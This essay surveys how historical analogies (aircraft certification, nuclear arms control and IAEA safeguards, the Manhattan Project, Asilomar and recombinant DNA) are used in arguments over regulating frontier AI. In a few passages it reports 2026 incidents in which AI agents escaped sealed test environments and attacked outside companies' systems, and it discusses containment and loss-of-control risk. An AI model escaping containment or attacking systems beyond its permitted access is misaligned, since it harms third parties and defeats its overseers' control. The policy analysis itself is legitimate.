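# Historical analogies in the regulation of frontier AI

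## How historical analogies are used in law and policy

In law and policy, a historical analogy is a comparison between a present problem and a past one, made to decide what to do now. In the debate over how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), company heads, officials, scholars and their critics have likened AI to nuclear weapons, aircraft, medicines, genetic engineering and encryption, among many other things. Each of these has its own history of regulation, so the choice of analogy often strongly influences the choice of rules for AI.

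In March 2024 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes restrictions on AI, wrote that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." On this analogy, requiring official approval before a company releases a model looks absurd, because nobody needs a licence to publish a theorem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied that November that anything can be called mathematics, including the firing of neurons in a brain (Fortune, 2024). His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people. It proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated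 AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

Andreessen wants the state to keep out, while Anthropic's CEO wants it to hold a veto. Both have money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that lock in its own dominance. The comparisons to software and to aircraft are both basically sound, since a model is software that runs on chips and also a product that might hurt a great many people. Asking which one AI resembles will therefore not settle the disagreement.

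They disagree about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, translate, and answer questions about law or biology. A model at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it two years later, so a statute needs a firmer definition. Amodei's proposal therefore covers models above a threshold of computing power. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cyber abilities he takes as proof that such models now have strategic consequences for nations.

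An argument by analogy has a simple form, which *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out with cigarettes. Governments regulate cigarettes; AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good; so governments should regulate AI. With B for cigarettes, A for AI and C for regulation:

B ⇒ C  
A ~ B  
∴ A ⇒ C

The analogy depends on the sign ~, which stands for "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways". The *source case* (B) is the past technology or episode that supplies the lesson. The *target case* (A) is the present question to which someone applies the lesson, here frontier AI. A *relevant similarity* is a shared feature that explains why a rule worked or failed in the source case; any other resemblance is a surface likeness. A likeness can be true without supporting the lesson. For example, critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning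 that they string words together by probability without grasping their meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) grants that the phrase fits how developers train the models but points out that it fails to capture what the models can do.

Andreessen's comparison has the same problem. States presumably leave mathematics unlicensed in large part because a theorem on paper does nothing by itself. That reason doesn't apply to a model that can carry out a cyberattack, however much mathematics the model contains.

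### Four uses of an analogy

People put analogies to at least four uses, and a comparison that serves well for one may be worthless for another.

A court uses an analogy as *precedent*. In common-law systems such as the American and the English, a court must follow a higher court's earlier ruling when the new case resembles the old one in the respects that mattered to the ruling. One lawyer argues that the cases are alike, and the other "distinguishes" the earlier one by pointing to a difference. It does not matter whether the old ruling turned out well: a lower court has to apply a bad precedent too. This use belongs to courts. (In gun cases American judges must also compare modern laws with historical ones, which in 2022 led one of them to propose appointing a historian.)

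Courts and regulators both use analogies for *classification*, to decide whether an existing rule covers something new. This use doesn't require evidence that the rule has worked well. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects examples. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may claim some of that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but may be liable for false or unlawful statements if a court regards the chatbot's answers as new content. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work. Others replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting.

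Regulators, legislators and the researchers who advise them more typically use a source case as *evidence* of which policies work. Amodei's appeal to the FAA, for example, is an empirical claim that holds only if certification made flying safer and frontier AI shares whatever made certification effective. The choice of source case also affects which policies people think of. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) arrives at audits, incident reports and export controls by comparing AI with nuclear technology, and at retraining, wage insurance and competition policy by comparing it with the Industrial Revolution. He thinks both comparisons hold, which is reasonable, but a legislature with limited time then cannot use them to decide where to begin.

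Commentators mostly use analogies to persuade, which is not dishonest unless someone treats the analogy as evidence. The title of a 2026 essay by the former American diplomat Ivo Daalder, *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, is nearly the whole argument. The investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The DMV is the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. Both the FAA and the DMV give official permission to use dangerous machines, so Amodei's comparison and Sacks's differ mostly in how the reader feels about the agency.

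### Two methods of testing an analogy

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on the use of history in government, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May present the swine flu scare of 1976 as a cautionary case. An army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of an influenza virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. With 1918 in mind, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after reports of a paralysing illness among the roughly 40 million people vaccinated.

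Neustadt and May recommend that, before deciding, policymakers write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then list the similarities and differences for each past case that comes to mind. In 1976 the officials knew of one death and a few other infections at one camp, and presumed that the virus would spread as it had in 1918. Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new fact would change one's mind, a question that Russell Alexander, a doctor on the government's vaccine committee, had asked at the time.

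Here is the exercise for the proposal to certify frontier models as the FAA certifies aircraft.

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | In 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and attacked outside companies' systems, as Daalder recounts. |
| Unclear | How well tests before release predict what a model will do once millions of people use it. |
| Presumed | Testers can find the serious dangers in time, and a government can undo a release. |
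| Likenesses | Few makers; a costly and complicated product; failures that can harm bystanders; buyers who cannot inspect what they buy. |
| Differences | An aircraft has one job and a model has no fixed list of uses. Some of the harm comes through malicious users. An authority can ground aircraft, but it cannot call back every copy of a file. |

The last difference matters most. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. While a company runs the model on its own servers, a government can order the company to switch it off. Once the public can download the weights, "reversing" the release has little effect, so the scheme depends on the presumption that tests find the danger beforehand. Alexander's question also has a fairly clear answer here. If a model passed every test and then did grave harm in one of Amodei's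 four areas, that should shake a supporter's confidence in the scheme.

Listing the similarities and differences between two cases does not show how much each one matters, and anyone can lengthen whichever list they prefer. The remedy is to remove every entry that has no bearing on why the rule worked in the source case, which requires knowing the history.

*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines how analogies shaped the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Khong argues that analogies help leaders define a situation, judge the stakes and find a course of action. They also influence leaders' views of whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. Khong found that officials used analogies in private deliberations too, contrary to sceptics' claim that leaders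 choose them afterwards to justify their decisions. He argues that the comparison with the Korean War explains both why the United States intervened and why President Johnson escalated gradually, because an American advance in Korea had brought China into that war. George Ball, a senior State Department official, cited the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu to argue against escalation, but lost. Khong also draws on psychology to explain why leaders use analogies badly. They pick a past case for its superficial similarities and then hold on to it despite contrary evidence.

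One can use his account as a test by asking, for each task, what the comparison has supplied and whether anything else supports it. Amodei's aircraft comparison defines frontier AI as a product safety problem and sets the stakes at the level of a bad accident. It also creates an expectation of success, because flying is now very safe, and that expectation needs its own evidence. Amodei seems aware of how much the comparison settles about the stakes, since he expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials and says the rules would then have to be harsher.

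### Maas's catalogue of AI analogies

Maas collected 55 analogies already used for AI and noted what each highlights for policymakers. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (an adviser, a weapon, the new electricity) or its side effects (a pollutant, a cause of catastrophe). Only a few refer to a past technology or upheaval. The list also includes "frontier", because the word suggests danger and opportunity in a wild place with little oversight.

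According to Maas, analogies influence what inventors build, which scholars study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame those problems, and how legislatures and courts respond. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between man and machine in the 1950s, and Soviet research turned away from thinking machines, while the Americans later spent $1 billion on a programme to build them. The US military called the internet a "space", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of a Cyber Command. Treating AI as a "product" invites product-safety law, which Maas warns does not address risks that arise during development.

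Most of this evidence is illustrative. The Soviet Union had other reasons to fall behind, and the United States might have founded a Cyber Command under any metaphor. Maas does cite one experiment, from 2011, in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour law-and-order policies than people who read about it as a "virus". A majority of the virus readers still favoured those policies, so the effect was real but modest.

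Maas declines to rank his 55 entries because, he argues, an analogy cannot be "wrong", only more or less suitable to a purpose. That standard may be adequate for analogies meant to persuade, but it is too lenient for those used as evidence. If the rule failed in the source case, or worked for a reason that does not apply to frontier AI, the inference is mistaken. Maas is more convincing when he warns that comparisons and definitions can become fixed in statute. American export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" without allowing for improvements in computing, and a law that defines frontier AI by computing power could become outdated in the same way.

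### The case against analogies, and the reply

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) argues for mostly replacing analogies with direct arguments about AI itself. Barnett objects that people mistake analogies for arguments and choose them to suit their conclusions. His example is a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but still maul its owner when it grows up. He asks why the comparison should be with a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Barnett accepts analogies that explain a new idea or help readers picture it, but he considers them weak evidence until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including inconvenient ones, and worked out how often the feared outcome occurred.

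Barnett argues that people choose analogies selectively when discussing how AI systems will behave. The same criticism applies to debates about regulation, where supporters of licensing cite aircraft and opponents cite software.

Barnett called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. In the comments on his post, David Manheim replied that this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", because it also rests on informal judgment but leaves the comparison unstated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom Barnett quotes, made a related point about people who are not worried by AI. He assumed that most of them also have an analogy in mind, something like a toaster or, more charitably, a tool that someone designed. Barnett answered that this caricatures the serious optimists, and he is probably right about them.

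The reply looks stronger when applied to officials. Maas cites the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who argues that people see a new technology through the frames they already have and feel more comfortable with the law as it stands. A regulator who refuses every comparison with aircraft or medicines will therefore probably treat frontier AI as software, because existing law mostly does, and so adopt Andreessen's analogy without having considered it.

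This shows that analogies are hard to escape, but not that they are good evidence. Chris Leong, another commenter, suggested always comparing an analogy with a plausible rival and saying where AI falls between the two. This takes little effort and would improve most speeches on the subject. Courts could not follow Barnett's advice, because precedent and classification are part of their work. Legislators and regulators could, and the right standard of evidence for them is his, which is to collect the cases in which a rule failed as well as those in which it worked. That standard is hard to meet because few dangerous technologies have a well-documented history of regulation, and people still dispute what happened with several of those that do.

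## Nuclear weapons control as a model for AI

Efforts to control nuclear weapons are among the best documented for any dangerous technology, and people who write about AI often draw on them. In 1946 governments tried to place atomic energy under international ownership but could not agree. From 1957 they instead built a system of inspection, which has lasted and been partly successful. Most proposals for AI borrow from the inspection system, though a few draw on the 1946 proposals.

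### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US State Department released the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote most of it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not trust inspection alone. If every country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess each plant's real purpose. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. Any country caught running an enrichment plant would be in breach, whatever purpose it claimed.

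That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on behalf of the United States. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. The Americans would give up their own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted existing weapons destroyed first. It rejected the plan, and in 1949 it tested a bomb of its own. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports their study and another by Zaidi and Dafoe, who attribute the failure to Cold War hostility, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics.

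President Eisenhower offered a more modest bargain, "Atoms for Peace", in 1953. Countries could get help with civil nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Its inspectors check what governments tell them, but it does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors, as Oppenheimer's authority would have. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. The five states that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection, in return for access to civil technology.

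### How safeguards work

*Safeguards* are the checks by which the IAEA verifies that a state has not turned civilian nuclear material into weapons. A state without nuclear weapons first declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, of everything that arrives and leaves. About once a year the operator measures what is physically there and calculates the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

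MUF = (B + X − Y) − E

B is the measured stock at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and E is the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should hold 110, so if the operator finds 109, the MUF is one kilogram. The result is almost never zero, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks in pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. They also take their own samples and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. It plans its inspections to detect a loss of that size in time for other governments to react.

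This procedure catches a government that diverts material it has declared, but it misses secret plants. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a hidden enrichment programme. The agency responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more sites in states that sign it and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The accounting did work in North Korea, where samples showed in 1992 that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. But inspectors rely on other states to act on the violations they report, and North Korea refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

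### How much credit the system deserves

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy predicted in 1963 there might be within a decade. A 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian, disputes how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors contributed to this apparent success. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and trade if they complied. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. Even China and France, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, joined only in 1992.

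The article also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. This overstates the effect of the 1981 strike on Iraq, since the hidden programme that inspectors found there in 1991 came after it. But the general argument is persuasive. Inspection seems to have worked best for governments that had already decided against the bomb, or whose protectors had decided for them, and that needed a way to prove it to their neighbours. Providing that proof is worthwhile, but this pattern also means that an inspectorate for AI would need great powers willing to put pressure on the countries that hold out.

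The same article adds that the world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) complains that people who recommend the Cold War as a model treat the nuclear danger as over, while Russia threatens to use smaller "tactical" weapons, which no treaty limits. Both objections apply mostly to proposals to keep the peace through deterrence, and less to the case for inspections, which exist to stop the spread of weapons.

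### What the proposals for AI would copy

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed two different nuclear agencies as models for overseeing AI. In 2023 he and two colleagues called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee the most powerful AI projects, with the authority to inspect systems, test them against safety standards and restrict their release. He has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports. The NRC licenses American power plants, checks that their reactors are safe and can shut one down. The IAEA cannot license plants or shut them down, and its inspectors check whether uranium is missing. A body that could hold back an unsafe AI model would be an international version of the NRC, which governments have never created for nuclear power.

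António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA to promote the safe use of AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the agency as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In 2026 Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, called for a treaty under which countries would inspect one another, modeled on the American-Soviet arms deals. Under those deals, the two rivals checked each other's arsenals directly rather than through a world agency.

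Other proposals start from the NPT. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would restrict powerful AI chips to states with adequate domestic regulation. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stay out. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on nuclear deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each great power would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. This requires no inspectors, but each side must be able to detect a rival's bid in time and sabotage it without starting a war.

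### Hatz's review of 43 studies

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examined what scholars have learned from such comparisons. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "Atoms for Peace", then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations, but left out proposals simply to extend existing treaties to AI weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

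Works on the early history of nuclear weapons cover the period when scientists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, the secret laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb. He infers that a leading AI project could not count on a long head start and so should not put off safety research until the last moment. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 serious people discussed ideas, such as international ownership, that would normally have seemed naive.

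Scholars of security and strategy mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investment in safety can raise overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, and found that sharing more complicated technology required more trust and required each side to reveal more about its own systems.

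The IAEA is the main model in works on international institutions, though most writers also explain why copying it would not work. They cite the agency's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development and the lack of a shared view of the danger. Writers on domestic safety regulation are more hopeful. One recommendation is "affirmative safety", already practised in the nuclear industry, which requires the operator to show that a risk is below a set limit rather than requiring the regulator to prove that it is above.

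Hatz's main conclusion is that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology miss much of what scholars use the analogy for. Scholars use it to describe strategic problems, to warn against policies that fail, and to make ambitious proposals respectable. She argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be as similar as copying an institution would.

She is right about the vocabulary, but drawing a warning from history requires a closer match between the cases than she allows. The usual lesson from the Baruch Plan is that a rival will refuse any deal that locks in the leader's advantage. It applies to AI only if there is again a leader, a suspicious rival and a deal that freezes their positions. These conditions seem to be met. Homeland Security News Wire says China has read recent American calls for an AI slowdown much as the Soviet Union read Baruch.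 The lesson holds because of this similarity, however different the technologies are.

Hatz's method also excluded writers who discussed the analogy but drew no recommendations from it, so her sample consists largely of people who found it worth using. The sample therefore cannot show whether nuclear history offers more lessons than the history of aviation or medicine. But the criticism of an "IAEA for AI" is more convincing because so much of it comes from scholars who were looking for nuclear lessons.

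Michael Vermeer's 2024 report for RAND, which Hatz cites, compares nuclear technology with the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Each of the four would suit a different set of facts about AI. Nuclear-style control makes sense if frontier AI can do harm on a vast scale and continues to depend on scarce equipment that inspectors can find. Technical bodies and private firms ran the Internet as it grew, and little of what they did needed official approval. That model would be reasonable if serious harm from AI proves rare or easy to repair. Encryption is software that people can copy across borders, and AI would resemble it if dangerous models came to run on ordinary computers. Genetic engineering would be the closest match if researchers agreed on the hazards and were willing to police their own laboratories. More than one of these conditions can hold at once. Training a frontier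 model takes enormous data centres, which suits nuclear-style control, but a finished model can spread like encryption software.

### Chips and weights

Comparisons between AI and nuclear material are often unclear about which part of AI is being compared, even though chips and model weights differ from each other about as much as either differs from uranium.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
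|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weighing and measuring | Yes, if they can find it | Only the copies they know about |
| Who holds it? | States, or firms under strict state control | Mostly private companies | Private companies, or anyone after a public release |
| Can the holder copy it? | No | No; few factories can make more | Yes, at almost no cost |
| What are its civilian uses? | Mainly power, medicine and research | Computing of every kind | Almost any work done on a computer |

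Chips fit the analogy of nuclear control best. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that governments can control chips because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, but concede that they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, thinks inspectors could make AI verification no harder than what they have handled before if they focus on hardware and start developing the methods early.

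Counting chips, however, would not reveal misuse in the way that counting plutonium can. A government that wants to make a bomb from civilian plutonium has to take it out of the declared stock, which leaves a gap in the accounts. A company can train a forbidden model on its declared chips without removing any, so the count would still match. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips had computed, without learning every trade secret in the data centre. Any threshold of computing power would also go out of date as chips and training methods improve, whereas the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium can stay fixed, since the amount in a bomb depends largely on physics.

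Nuclear-style material accounting would not detect the theft of model weights, because copying the file leaves the original in place and the "material unaccounted for" (MUF) is zero. A company can also publish the file deliberately, and two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs* point out that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to this. Protecting weights is therefore closer to protecting a bomb's design than to guarding its plutonium. The American government protected bomb designs through secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act, but Soviet spies had obtained designs before the Act passed.

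Critics emphasize ownership. Homeland Security News Wire says that nuclear technology was more straightforward to regulate because states developed it, and the *Foreign Affairs* article makes a similar contrast with commercial AI. But private ownership is compatible with regulation. Private companies have run American nuclear plants for decades under NRC licences, and the IAEA inspects privately owned plants in many countries. Regulation was easier because the American state controlled the material first and let companies in later, on its own terms, whereas AI companies built their industry before there was a regulator. A government can still require licences in an existing industry, but it will face owners with a great deal to lose.

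Homeland Security News Wire argues, under a heading about the "demon core", that nuclear accidents happened despite regulation and that regulation would therefore do little for AI safety. The demon core was a sphere of plutonium that killed two Los Alamos physicists in accidents in 1945 and 1946. Both accidents happened before the United States had a civilian nuclear regulator, so they are poor evidence that regulators fail.

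AI Frontiers objects that AI is fundamentally unlike nuclear technology because it is general-purpose. The number of uses matters less than whether inspectors can tell them apart. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons makers usually want about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, but an inspector can measure the difference. The NPT relies on that measurement when it offers states civil technology in exchange for a promise not to build weapons. The most serious obstacle to an NPT for AI is that inspectors cannot distinguish uses this way by testing a model's weights. A frontier model that finds flaws in software so that engineers can repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker.

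The remaining difference is agreement on the danger, which critics slightly overemphasize. The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Models have escaped from test environments, but so far the damage has been limited and remote from most people's lives. However, the Baruch Plan failed even though Hiroshima was a recent memory. Boudreaux and colleagues better explain the NPT's success. By the 1960s the two superpowers could destroy each other, and each had realized that it would be worse off if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. On this view, a disaster might lead to discussion of an AI treaty, but the United States and China would sign one only if each thought it gained from the other's restraint.

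### Finger on the button: Gibbons and the Manhattan Project

Rebecca Gibbons's essay *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), published at the end of September, rejects some uses of the nuclear analogy and adopts others. It starts with command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can remove him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. AI executives answer to investors, and Gibbons wants regulation to supply the missing checks.

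The comparison with nuclear weapons supports the case against giving one person control over the release of frontier AI models. US presidents have sole authority to order a nuclear strike largely because enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour, which leaves no time for a committee to decide. No one has to release an AI model that quickly, so the main justification for sole authority over nuclear weapons does not apply to AI.

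In her War on the Rocks essay, Gibbons then discusses what the Pentagon calls "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. Unlike states guarding warheads, AI companies make money by spreading their products as widely as possible. She cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. She concludes that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI, and recommends stricter test environments, delays in deploying more capable models and strict limits on AI that improves itself. The incident supports her on containment, because guards have to keep thieves away from a warhead but don't have to stop the warhead itself from escaping.

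Gibbons's third subject, the Manhattan Project, matters because it can lead to the opposite of the restraint that people who cite the IAEA want. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the present contest "Manhattan Project 2". In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might be building a bomb, and Gibbons recalls that he came to consider the letter his greatest regret.

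Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued. This shows that a race can continue after the threat that justified it has gone. It doesn't prove that racing is always a mistake, since in 1939 nobody could be sure what German physicists would achieve. Anyone who proposes a Manhattan Project for AI should therefore say what evidence about China would lead them to stop.

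Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws a different lesson from the same project: that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral responsibility. The responsibility is hard to deny, but the historical record gives less support to the claim about influence. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that the Germans had no bomb, and the work went on without him. Leo Szilárd, who drafted Einstein's letter, had earlier urged physicists to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. In a study that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace judges that he had limited or ambiguous success at best.

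### The case for limited lessons

Few of the critics want to discard nuclear history entirely. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an October 2026 podcast episode, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international frameworks, as with nuclear weapons. American history fits their advice, since Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, eleven years before the IAEA existed. A government with no power to inspect its own AI companies would also have little to offer foreign inspectors.

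In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth defends the analogy for its ideas about strategy, using two models from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperation. Rivals who play it repeatedly can settle into a stable arrangement, as the superpowers did through deterrence. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and a driver who is sure the other will not swerve does best to swerve himself. Kluth sees nothing stable about AI, so he thinks Chicken describes the AI race better. Its players can lose control and collide by accident, which in the case of AI, he writes, could mean extinction.

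If American and Chinese leaders believed that an AI race would end in disaster for both countries unless one slowed down, each would have a selfish reason to slow down even if the other refused. Neither has done so, which suggests that they do not expect a disaster, or that each expects the other to give way. Inspections help in a Prisoner's Dilemma because they expose cheating, but in a game of Chicken the players first have to believe that they will crash if neither gives way. Comparisons with nuclear war may not be the best way to persuade them. *Today's AI Threat*, a paper from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that such comparisons encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

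*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes even limited agreements. It starts from the fact that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. The same was true of nuclear weapons, and the superpowers still signed agreements to limit them, though mainly where each could check that the other was complying.

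In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check whether suspicious tremors were secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on a number. That August they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal.

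Scharre and Lamberth, two of the scholars in Hatz's review, recommend a similar approach to military AI, limiting only specific capabilities that both sides want to restrict and can verify. For frontier AI, this probably means starting with the chips in large data centres and making no commitments about model weights, which nobody can check. Such a deal can leave the larger problem unsolved. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, both superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years, and the Soviet arsenal grew many times over.

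## Recombinant DNA and the disputed lesson of Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1974 the American biologists developing the technique asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments until they understood the dangers better. The next year they held a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, which has become the usual example of scientists restraining themselves in time. The biologists acted before anyone had come to harm, whereas governments began trying to control nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima. Asilomar therefore appeals to people who want AI developers to slow down, but historians and participants disagree about what it achieved.

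### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Two years later such experiments had become much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen were using an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. When Boyer described the results at a conference in June 1973, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. The participants wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences to ask for a study of the hazards.

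The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they lacked. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, or to the DNA of other viruses. Boyer and Cohen also signed, so the leaders of the field were deferring their own work as well as asking others to do so.

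### Who came to Asilomar, and what they discussed

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, others whom the session chairmen picked, and experts on the hazards. The National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paid for the meeting. Both agencies also funded molecular biology.

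Four of the five subjects on the programme were technical, and the fifth covered ethics and law. The conference focused throughout on how to do the experiments safely. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* does not mention biological weapons or altering human genes. Yet *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) points out that the possibility of new weapons had worried many people in the 1950s and 1960s. On the third day participants received, but never formally discussed, an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. In it, the group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own.

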